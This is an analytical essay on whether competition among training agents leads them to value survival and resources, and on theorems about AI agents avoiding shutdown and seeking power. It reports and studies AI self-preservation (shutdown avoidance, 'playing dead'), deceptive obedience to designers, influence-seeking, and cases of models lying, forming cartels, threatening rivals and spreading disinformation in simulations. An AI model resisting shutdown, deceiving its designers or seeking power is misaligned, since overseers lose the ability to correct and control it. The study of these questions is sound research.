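None of these experiments trained several learning agents together. At most, they included a scripted partner or simulated monsters, so they cannot show whether competition makes survival or resources a more likely proxy than other correlated goals.

An experiment in the foraging world could test whether competition has an effect beyond that of scarcity. Experimenters could train four agents together, with reward only for food, and then test each one alone in a grid with far more food than it could eat. They would measure how often it still guarded the patch or passed up food to stay near it. For comparison, they would train other agents alone, with food just as scarce as it had been for the group. Those agents might guard the patch too, since a shortage of keys was enough to produce hoarding in a maze with no rivals. Only a difference between the two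 groups would therefore be evidence that competition had an effect of its own.

A third group could train against rivals that follow fixed rules. If agents trained against learning rivals guarded the patch more than this group did, the likely cause would be the changing challenges those rivals create, not just the presence of rivals that eat the food.

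## Why competition among agents may favour survival and resources

The idea that competition makes agents more likely to adopt survival and resources as goals comes mainly from an argument Richard Ngo made a year before the first of those experiments. He reasoned from what competing agents have to do to earn reward to what they might come to want.

### From pressure to motive

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo (2020) imagines agents that share a large simulated world and earn reward for something simple, such as gathering food. Because they compete for the food, they might do better by working out the physics of their world, inventing ways to communicate or forming coalitions. None of these is part of the reward function. Ngo predicts that the most interesting and intelligent behaviour of such agents will come from pressures from other agents, and only indirectly from the reward.

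Some behaviours the agents learn, such as blocking a path, will help only in particular situations. Others help in almost every episode, and Ngo expects these to include gathering resources and building coalitions. Staying alive seems to be another, since a dead forager earns no more reward. If a subgoal still helps when the task is reversed, that is a sign it is this general. An agent rewarded for planting trees and one rewarded for felling them would both do better with good tools and plenty of energy. If a single agent trained on both tasks, neither planting nor felling would always lead to reward, but having tools and energy would.

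The next step is the least certain. Ngo argues that if training reinforces a subgoal often enough and for long enough, the subgoal may become a *core motivation*, which the agent keeps when its task changes. He doubts that a little further training would remove it. In his example, an agent that has come to value amassing resources is then trained to run a company, and its designers don't want it to hoard. The agent could lose the old goal, or it could work out that obeying its designers for now is the best way to gain resources later. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it requires only one new inference, while the first requires undoing something that training reinforced for a very long time.

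Ngo's argument differs from a better-known one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that survival and resources would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Bostrom starts with an agent that already has a goal, while Ngo is explaining how training gives agents goals, which depends on which subgoals led to reward in the episodes the agent experienced. Guarding the middle of the grid led to reward for the foragers because food grew there, but it would be useless for most goals. Most goals would be easier to achieve if an agent could stop its designers from changing its parameters, but no forager has had the chance to do this, so training can't have reinforced it. Theorems about power-seeking mostly concern whether a subgoal is useful for many goals, and don't show what training rewarded.

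In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo lists the claims that training among other agents is one of the most likely ways to build general AI and one of the most dangerous, but he says he doesn't believe all eight as stated. Another of the claims is that such training makes new safety techniques possible, and he has proposed using it to teach obedience.

### Long lives and high returns

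An invented example shows how closely survival and reward can go together. Suppose the foraging grid has so much food that nobody starves, but rivals can kill one another. Some foragers live for 10 steps and others for 100. Half of each group eat 0.9 items per step on average, and half eat 1.1. With one point per item and no discounting, they earn:

| Lifetime in steps | Items eaten per step | Return |
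|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 110 |

A forager's return correlates at about 0.99 with its lifetime but at only about 0.12 with its rate of eating, so how long it lived predicts its return much better than how well it foraged.

If the designers made every forager live for exactly 100 steps, the returns would be 90 and 110, and the whole difference would come from foraging. Because lifetime would no longer vary, training would not reinforce behaviour for prolonging life.

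Rivals that keep finding new ways to kill an agent would keep its lifetime uncertain, so training would continue to reward whatever helped it survive. An agent that faced only a fixed danger might learn to avoid it and live for 100 steps every time, after which training would improve only its foraging.

We can't tell which goal the agents acquire from the correlation alone, even if it is 0.99. If a coin toss decided how long each forager lived, the table would look the same, but no action would make a long life more likely. The foragers would still learn only to eat, because training reinforces actions that raise the return.

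The correlation also depends on which agents are in the table, and these four eat at nearly the same rate. A forager that cared only about staying alive would need just one item every ten steps, as in the original foraging world, so it would earn 10 points in a life of 100 steps, less than the 11 points of the better forager that died after 10 steps. Training would therefore soon correct an agent that pursued only survival, so a desire to survive could last only in an agent that also wanted to eat.

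An agent that wants only food will avoid danger just as well as one that also wants to live, if it can foresee the food it would lose by dying. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead might do better with a separate aversion to danger, just as Singh and colleagues' agent did better with a reward for drinking. If so, survival is more likely to become a goal in itself while agents are still poor planners.

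### Motives that come before planning

Animals had simple attractions and aversions long before any of them could plan. An animal that flees predators can survive and reproduce without understanding the danger, but predicting an attack doesn't help an animal that has no inclination to move. If agents in training develop in the same order, they will already avoid danger and grab food when they begin to plan.

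It is unclear whether these early tendencies later become goals that the agent plans for or remain reflexes alongside its planning. The difference matters in a new environment, where a reflex to walk up to food may be useless, but an agent that plans how to get resources could find new ways to get them.

It is also unclear whether early motives are harder to remove. Later skills might depend on them so heavily that training couldn't remove the motives without damaging the skills. But long training might reduce an early motive to something simple enough for designers to find and edit.

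The order depends on the environment. Early reflexes are useful where certain sights reliably mean food or danger. They would be much less useful where an agent could tell good from bad only by careful reasoning or with the help of others.

### Policies that seek influence

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that agents train together. He worried about policies that understand the world well and seek to increase their own influence. Such a policy would score well under almost any training reward, because designers keep and rely on the policies that score well. It would therefore earn reward as a means of gaining influence, whereas in Ngo's argument resources matter at first because they help an agent earn reward.

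Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. One reason for concern is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while few match the goal the designers intend. But training gradually modifies successful policies rather than picking policies at random, so agents might learn to do roughly the right thing before they were sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano replies that they would eventually become that sophisticated. If their grasp of the intended goal were still imperfect, making them slightly more influence-seeking would improve their score just as well as correcting the goal.

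Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if designers made a serious effort to prevent it. His argument applies only to agents that understand how they gain influence, so it doesn't cover simple foragers. In his account, competition can also restrain influence-seeking. He compares influence-seeking policies to corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, which can come to dominate a system unless competition or a deliberate effort holds them back.

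### Fighting over apples

Experiments with competing agents give good evidence for at least the first part of Ngo's argument, that rivals create pressures that aren't part of the reward. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth one point each. Each apple grows back some time after an agent picks it. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Hits don't change either agent's reward, so the only reason to attack is to get more apples.

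The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed away. After training the agents for 40 million steps, they measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed a rival for a long time. These differences appeared early in training. When further training changed the rate of fire, the rate almost always rose.

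Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, probably because an attack benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. But when apples were plentiful enough, even these agents did not learn to attack, because the apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them.

Agents with larger networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so some peaceful agents may have been unable to aim. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, apparently because the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aim. So agents can learn to protect themselves even though being hit doesn't directly reduce their reward.

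Most of the versions of the game that posed a dilemma worked like a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both agents did better if neither attacked than if both did, but each did better by attacking, whatever the other did. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses a version of Gathering to study language models that write policies, also notes that aggression wastes time and reduces total welfare.

The attacks look like a means of getting apples, since agents did not learn to attack when they had nothing to gain. To find out whether some agents had come to value removing rivals, researchers could train agents where apples are scarce, move them to a place where apples are plentiful, and count their shots. Leibo and colleagues already paired agents from both kinds of environment to estimate the payoffs, so counting shots in such matches would be a simple extension. But agents that kept firing might do so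 out of habit, and Leibo and colleagues interpret their model as covering only social behaviour that arises by habit, without deliberation.

### Locking up the ramps

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI found a longer chain of such pressures in a game of hide-and-seek, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody earned points.

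The agents could move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Apart from a penalty for straying too far outside the arena, the reward depended only on who could see whom, so agents were not directly rewarded for moving or locking objects.

At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in. The hiders then needed only 10 million more games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

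The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the unused boxes before they built anything.

By then the hiders used much of their preparation time to secure objects they didn't need, only to keep the seekers from using them. They would have had no reason to do this without opponents that used ramps and boxes. The presence of rivals made control over resources valuable, even though the reward was not based on resources.

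Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents' abilities transferred to five new tasks. They reset the last layer of the agents' networks, trained them further, and compared them with networks trained from scratch and networks first trained to seek novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both at three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the networks first trained to seek novelty at keeping track of boxes that moved out of sight. At building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final reward as the networks trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly.

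This last result is surprising because the agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with one another to reuse easily. The tests can't show what the agents wanted, because each task came with a new reward and the researchers measured how well the agents learned to earn it. But the results are a reason not to assume that whatever agents practise longest will carry over to a new situation.

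### Recent contests

More recent work also finds that competing agents learn behaviours that their reward does not specify. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained drones to win races against each other. The drones learned to overtake and block their opponents, and their policies worked more reliably on real drones than policies trained alone with a reward for progress along the course.

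Competition can also favour behaviour that has little to do with survival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent increase in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The models did this even when explicitly instructed to remain truthful.

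Another case comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models often lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in the simulation. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it trained Claude Opus 4.8 without either, the behaviour disappeared. This is good evidence that the training caused the behaviour, but the models could have behaved this way just to make money in the game.

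In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models compete in debates, and the paper describes their objective as including a "survival instinct". But this instinct is part of the reward the researchers define:

R = λ₁ · (success at the task) + λ₂ · (success against rivals)

When λ₂ is above zero, agents are directly rewarded for beating their rivals. The study can therefore show how agents behave under such a reward, but not whether they would acquire a survival goal without one.

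None of these studies shows agents valuing survival or resources for their own sake. Agents that cared only about apples, staying hidden or winning would have had reason to behave the same way, because the behaviour helped them succeed in their training games. The experiments with surplus keys and shields came closer to showing a separate goal, but they did not include rivals that were also learning.

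### How long a motive might last

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives some support to Ngo's claim that a little retraining wouldn't remove any desire for resources that competition produced. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. It counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice, and makes the choices in about the same proportion. The more deeply the agent has learned to follow the rule, the longer it takes to unlearn it in a later environment that rewards only the task.

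The same arithmetic applies to hoarding. If such an agent starts with no preference and hoarding succeeds 1,000 times in a row, it will need another 1,000 cases where only sharing succeeds before it hoards only half the time. Retraining much shorter than the original training would leave most of the tendency in place. An agent with a limited memory would change sooner.

Real networks don't keep such counts, and Brennan and colleagues say their experiments with small networks don't establish that deployed language models work this way. Brown and Young's maze agents did show similar persistence. But the model doesn't cover Ngo's other suggestion, that an agent might keep its old goal and pretend to have changed.

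### When competition favours cooperation

In Leibo and colleagues' other game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a third. When one of them catches the prey, every hunter within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Increasing the reward for joint captures made the agents hunt together more. Some met up before hunting, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game but fought more in Gathering. So whether more capable agents fight more or cooperate more depends on which takes more skill.

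Pressure to survive can also lead to cooperation. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites one study in which competition between groups helped maintain cooperation among language model agents, and another in which survival incentives and scarce resources led to more cooperative social structures. It contrasts these with the debate study, where competition made the models worse at their task.

The same selection pressure can affect different agents differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 models started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini models often cooperated less than 60 per cent of the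 time. The models' existing dispositions probably explain much of the difference.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that training could also favour traits like aggression and spite if it selects agents for performance relative to others. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that tags a rival loses 1 point and the rival loses 50, so the agent lowers its own score but gains 49 points relative to that rival.

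### When gathering doesn't pay

Some competition doesn't reward gathering resources because there are none to gather. For example, designers can train one network to generate realistic images and another to tell them from real photographs. Each network's progress makes the other's task harder, but neither can die or run out of resources.

Agents that gather things may learn to value only those particular things. An agent trained in Gathering might value apples, or just green squares, without any general idea of resources. Training would favour the general idea more strongly if the useful objects kept changing, such as from apples in one world to boxes in another. The large, varied simulations that Ngo had in mind might provide this variety. The games above each had only a few kinds of useful object, so they are a weak test of whether agents would learn to value resources in general.

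### The human example

Much of the appeal of Ngo's argument comes from human evolution. He suggests that competition with other people led humans to develop many dangerous traits, such as deception, manipulation and hunger for power. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but many people want power and wealth for their own sake, which looks like the kind of substitution he predicts.

Even this example is hard to interpret. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* points out that evolution gave people a direct drive for power, so it is difficult to tell how much they pursue influence because they reason that it is useful. It also notes that interactions among humans led to altruism, which makes the overall effect of training many agents together very hard to predict.

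There is also disagreement about whether training corresponds to human evolution or to learning within a person's lifetime. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* distinguishes two ways of developing AI. In one, training plays the role of evolution, and drives could form inside a network as they formed in the brain. In the other, designers play the role of evolution by writing the reward function and the learning algorithm, and training corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime. In that case, designers could include a fear of death or leave it out, as Jaderberg and colleagues included a penalty for being tagged. But this doesn't fully answer Ngo, because people can also acquire new desires within a lifetime, such as a desire for money.

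Evolution doesn't always favour individuals that protect themselves. Brennan and colleagues describe copies of an agent that choose between two actions. The first is the right choice in 80 per cent of generations and the second in the remaining 20 per cent, and copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. If every copy chooses the first action, the lineage dies out the first time the second is right. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80 per cent of copies choose the first action and 20 per cent choose the second. Each copy then has only a 68 per cent chance of choosing correctly, compared with 80 per cent if it always chose the first action.

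Today's most capable AI systems also differ from humans in that they are language models, which learn first from human text rather than from a simulated struggle for food. They could pick up human attitudes to power and survival from that text without competing against other agents. Ngo did think in 2020 that GPT-3, an early language model, came closest to his picture of long general training followed by brief training on particular tasks, though he wasn't sure it was useful to describe it as having motivations. Anderson expects AI companies to train agents together in more complex ways, but says the only joint training publicly known so far teaches agents to work as assistants to another agent.

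In the discussion of *Eight claims*, one commenter objected that evolution among rivals also made people honest. Another replied that this depended on conditions that AI systems may lack, such as having relatives to help who share one's genes. He quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who imagined a rare gene that makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child, with a one in ten chance of drowning themselves. If the child is their own, it has an even chance of carrying the gene, so five copies of the gene survive for each one lost.

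Copies of an AI agent share all their parameters, so the same rescue would save ten copies for each one lost. If designers selected networks by how well all their copies did together, that selection could favour agents that sacrifice themselves for one another. The foragers would not learn to do this, because each learns from its own reward and rescuing others would only leave it with less food. Agents that learned to sacrifice themselves for their copies would not necessarily do the same for people.

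## What learned goals imply about shutdown in new situations

An agent might resist shutdown without valuing its own life. A forager that wants only food can't eat once someone has switched it off, so if it understands this, it has a reason to keep away from the switch. Survival is then a means to whatever goal the agent has learned. Ngo's argument relies on training in which staying alive kept leading to reward, but an agent could have this reason to avoid shutdown even if it trained alone and was never in danger. Several theorems concern how many goals would give an agent such a reason.

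### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines which actions are usually optimal in a given world when the reward could be almost anything. It takes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and rearranges those numbers among the states in every possible way. It then compares how many arrangements favour each action.

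In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost enters a single "game over" state and stays there, while a player who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of other situations and settle in one of them. If rewards are assigned to all these situations at random, the highest reward is much more likely to fall on one of those thousands than on "game over". Most assignments of rewards therefore make staying alive the best policy for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

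Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to a range of decision-makers that need not be optimal. But counting arrangements gives each one equal weight, whereas Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. Their model also leaves out training, which narrows the goals an agent might have.

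### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the same kind of counting to training-compatible goals, the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. It divides the states of the world into those the agent visited in training and those it did not.

The agent then finds itself in a state it has never visited. One action shuts it down for certain, and it collects the reward of the shutdown state once. The other actions keep it running. Some of the states it can then reach are *recurrent*, which means that the agent has a policy that is certain to bring it back to them again and again. For each recurrent state, let V be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted:

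V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · (1 if the agent is in that state at step t, otherwise 0) ], for t = 1, 2, 3, …

If the agent can enter a state immediately and stay there forever, V is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 for γ = 0.95. If it takes 80 steps to get there, V is only 0.35 for γ = 0.95, but 45 for γ = 0.99.

Suppose that shutdown is the best choice under some training-compatible goal. Let r_off be the reward of the shutdown state and r_on the reward of a recurrent state with V greater than 1. Since shutdown is at least as good as returning to the recurrent state for ever,

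r_off ≥ V · r_on

Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down earn r_on and staying on earn at least V · r_off. If no reward is negative and r_off is above zero, V · r_off is larger than r_on, so the agent should stay on. The new goal is still training-compatible, because the agent visited neither state in training.

With n recurrent states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown can be turned into n different goals that favour staying on. No two goals that favour shutdown produce the same result, because each swap moves the large reward to a different state or starts from a different set of rewards. So for every goal that favours shutdown there are at least n that favour avoiding it. Leaving aside goals that make the agent indifferent, the share that favour avoiding shutdown is at least

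n / (n + 1)

A higher γ raises V above 1 for more states, which increases n.

To get from this count to a prediction about a trained agent, Krakovna and Kramar make several assumptions, which they describe as simplifying:

- The agent learns a goal in training, which a reward function can represent, and acts optimally for that goal.
- Training picks the goal at random from the training-compatible ones, all of them equally likely.
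- The world has a finite number of states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high enough to make V greater than 1 for at least one recurrent state within reach.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The proof also seems to require that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. If it could have reached one but never did, a very high reward there would make its training behaviour suboptimal, so a swap could produce a goal that is no longer training-compatible.

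### Four states

In a small example, an agent with γ = 0.95 can shut down or move to one of three other states, A, B and C, and stay there forever. One of the four states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, and each is equally likely to have the 1.

| State that pays | Return from shutting down | Best return from staying on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 0 | Shut down |
| A | 0 | 20 | Stay on |
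| B | 0 | 20 | Stay on |
| C | 0 | 20 | Stay on |

Three of the four goals favour avoiding shutdown, which equals the bound for n = 3. The share is often much higher, because shutdown gives its reward only once, so it is the best choice only if that reward is at least twenty times that of any other state. If the four rewards were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown would be the best choice in about one case in 32,000.

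If every state instead has a reward of −1, the agent loses 1 point by shutting down and 20 by staying on, so shutdown is best. Swapping rewards between states doesn't change this, because they are all the same. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an earlier result of this kind, in which every state has a negative reward except the shutdown state, which has zero. An optimal agent that knows its environment will then shut down as soon as it can.

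Negative rewards are common in practice. Brown and Young's maze agents lost 0.1 points for every step that didn't reach the right object. An agent that had learned exactly that reward would do best to shut down if it were in a maze without the object.

The example also depends on what happens to reward after shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent stays in the shutdown state and keeps receiving that state's reward. If every state gives a reward of −1, the agent would lose 20 points whatever it did, so it would have no preference about shutdown. Which model is more suitable depends on whether the agent's goal concerns only what happens while it is running.

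### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. If past experience didn't constrain behavior in new situations, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with every additional way to misbehave.

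Thorstad argues that capable AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and use them in new cases. An agent that has never been in a particular shutdown situation may have been in similar ones and learned to honour shutdown requests. The maze-solver from the earlier experiments supports his general point that what agents learn in training carries over to new cases. Its training did not constrain how it valued squares far from the top right, so a goal picked at random could have sent it almost anywhere. Instead, it was drawn to the cheese and the corner, both of which had been associated with reward.

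The counting argument doesn't need exactly equal probabilities, however. Suppose that a goal favouring shutdown can be up to k times as likely as each of the goals the swaps turn it into. The same reasoning then shows that, again leaving aside indifferent agents, the probability of avoiding shutdown is at least

n / (n + k)

With n = 3 and k = 27, this is only 10 per cent, but with n = 3,000 and the same k, it is 99 per cent. Thorstad's snake example suggests that k can grow along with n, because a well-taught person doesn't become more likely to misbehave when there are more ways to do it. The disagreement is therefore about how strongly training favours goals that permit shutdown.

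One reply is that the goals agents carry over from training often give them a reason to keep running. An agent that learned to run to the right can't do so after shutdown, and one that learned to collect keys can't collect them. If such an agent can plan and understands what shutdown does, we can expect it to avoid shutdown. This argument depends on what the agent learned to value, so it doesn't require a theorem about most goals or the assumption that the agent's goal was picked at random.

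Thorstad also argues that being asked to shut down can give an agent a reason to do so. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running might still shut down when people ask, because it cares about their wishes or because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. This argument works for an agent whose goals include what people want. But to a forager that wants only food, the request matters only as a warning that someone may be about to stop it eating. Thorstad replies to this kind of worry that one must defend the assumption that an agent won't care about people.

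How far lessons about shutdown carry over also depends on how new the situation is. Krakovna and Kramar assume a world that shares no states with training, while Gunter and colleagues study small changes. Suppose that every policy whose return is within ε of the best possible shuts down within N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently similar world, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, unless the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. The proof applies to agents that nearly maximise a known reward, so it doesn't rule out a learned goal that differs from that reward.

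### Counting sheep

In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad uses the counting argument to support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, only count sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. Replacing shutdown with 97 such states in the four-state example makes 100 states in total. If exactly one state gives reward, and each is equally likely to be that one, then the agent does best by entering Dreamland under 97 of the 100 possible goals.

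This result seems implausible, because it implies that designers could fix resistance to shutdown just by offering agents enough sheep. An agent that cares about food would more plausibly treat all 97 states as the same place with no food in it. But then we can't predict much about what the agent will do by counting states, including the states that favour staying on.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values shows what values it could easily have had. A person who would help an old lady across the street, and would never rob her, is not merely lucky to have those values. That there are also ways to blackmail or murder her doesn't make it more likely that the person could have turned out a criminal. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include learning, so it can't show how close a trained agent came to having other values. Krakovna and Kramar do include training, but they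 assume an answer by treating the agent's goal as a random choice among the goals compatible with that training.

These objections are convincing reasons not to treat n/(n + 1) as the probability that a real agent will resist shutdown, but they don't show that the probability is low. The four-state example still supports a more modest claim, that good behaviour in training does not always determine what an agent will do when it first has a chance to shut down.

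### When power is a useful prediction

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a version of the argument that relies less on counting states. On his account, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every combination of probabilities over outcomes that the other does, and some additional ones.

Once an agent is destroyed, it can't affect the world, so only one result is possible. If the agent could have produced the same result by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it every option that destruction would, and usually more. Whatever its goal, it can't do worse by surviving, and for some goals it will do better. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose the position with more power. If that position also widens its options in every direction, any agent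 that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

This is the best reply to Dreamland. If the outcomes are events in the outside world, having a hundred ways to count sheep doesn't expand what an agent can achieve, but staying active does. Tarsney's argument does rely on the idealisation that an agent can bring about the same results by doing nothing as it would by dying. This assumption fails for the agent that loses a point for every step it runs. It could also fail if the designers would replace a dead agent with a better one. For example, a forager that wanted the whole group to eat well might do more good by dying so that a faster forager could replace it.

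Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney shows that no complete ranking by power can then predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. With four possible outcomes, suppose an agent has to choose between two powers:

| | Rule out one outcome, leaving the others at 1/3 each | Raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each |
|---|---|---|
| Agent for which three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
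| Agent for which one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals. Even when power is measured numerically, as Turner and colleagues do, the more powerful option in one of their examples was the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

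Tarsney concludes that predictions about power are most informative for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome they like. That position is at least as good as any other for every goal, but an agent might still not seek it if it already expected a very good outcome or if the attempt required too great a sacrifice. If future agents have many strong rivals, and seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other things, we may not be able to predict much about their behavior from the fact that power is useful. The theorems are therefore least informative in the competitive settings Ngo had in mind, although survival alone is a simpler case than power in general.

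### Survival as a means and as an end

An agent that values survival for its own sake and one that values it only as a means may both avoid the same off switch, but they should behave differently once their other goals are met. Suppose a forager has learned to want one item of food per episode and nothing else. It values survival only as a means to eating, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown before it eats but is indifferent afterwards. A forager that also valued survival for its own sake would still want to keep running.

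Experimenters could test this by giving both foragers their item and then requiring a little effort to avoid shutdown, such as holding down a lever that uses some energy. A forager that values only food and has eaten enough has no reason to hold the lever. One that holds it might value survival, or it might only have a habit of pulling levers near danger, so the experimenters would also have to make the shutdown switch look unlike any threat the forager met in training.

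Few goals have such a clear end. The foragers in the original world could always eat another item, and an agent that has to keep a room warm is never done. An agent may also keep running to check that it has succeeded. Krakovna and Kramar's setting leaves out finished goals in practice, because a recurrent state gives reward again on every visit. For goals like these, an agent that values survival only as a means can keep avoiding shutdown for as long as one that values survival for its own sake, so it would be hard to tell them apart with a shutdown test. *SurvAIval* (2026), which tests language model agents, includes in its definition of self-preservation behaviour that prevents shutdown and so lets the agent keep pursuing its goal.

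A direct dislike of danger helps poor planners most. As agents get better at planning, they should more often seek survival as a means to their goals, because a simple forager may never work out that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. A single agent could have both motives, and training that removed its dislike of danger would leave the other in place.

### From avoiding shutdown to harming people

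Neither kind of motive implies that an agent will harm anyone. A Pac-Man agent that turns away from a ghost avoids its own end without harming anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power harms others in this way. Their theorems, like Krakovna and Kramar's, don't include people whom an agent could harm.

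Thorstad similarly objects that the theorems show, at most, that an agent with a harmful plan would resist people who tried to stop it, not that it would have such a plan. He also distinguishes between finding power useful and wanting it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that agents want power enough to accept the consequences for humanity.

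One agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, as on the foraging grid, where an item that one forager eats is lost to the rest. Whether an agent that wants to stay on conflicts with people therefore depends on what else it wants and whether they try to stop it.

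Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he leaves open how hard it will be to give them good ones. But he says the exact odds may not matter much for deciding whether to worry, since a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming. Resistance to shutdown also matters for agents that cause harm for some other reason. Gunter and colleagues argue that an agent that sought power but didn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people could switch it off as soon as they noticed.

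## Evidence from language model agents

Several language models have avoided being switched off in experiments, and some have killed simulated rivals for their energy. It is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning taught them to do this, because they may already have picked up human attitudes to survival from earlier training. The foragers had no earlier training, but developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human text, and then usually on example answers. Reinforcement learning comes later, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

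A model that resists shutdown may therefore be imitating people. It may also have misunderstood its instructions, or be trying to finish its task. Ngo's mechanism is a further possibility, in which training rewarded survival or resources so often that the model now pursues them for their own sake. These explanations differ in what should change the behaviour:

| Explanation | What should change the behaviour |
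|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Presenting the same situation differently, for example as a game |
| Unclear instructions | Stating which instruction takes priority |
| Completing the task | Letting the model finish first, or making resistance useless for the task |
| A goal reinforced in training | Changing what the training rewarded |

### How much training involves other agents

Developers have published little about how much they train language models together. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed papers and company documents up to May 2026 and found the clearest case in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a system that splits a complex task into parts and works on them at the same time. According to the Kimi team's announcement, a main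 agent can direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps. But this training updated only the main agent's parameters, and the sub-agents worked for the main agent instead of competing with it.

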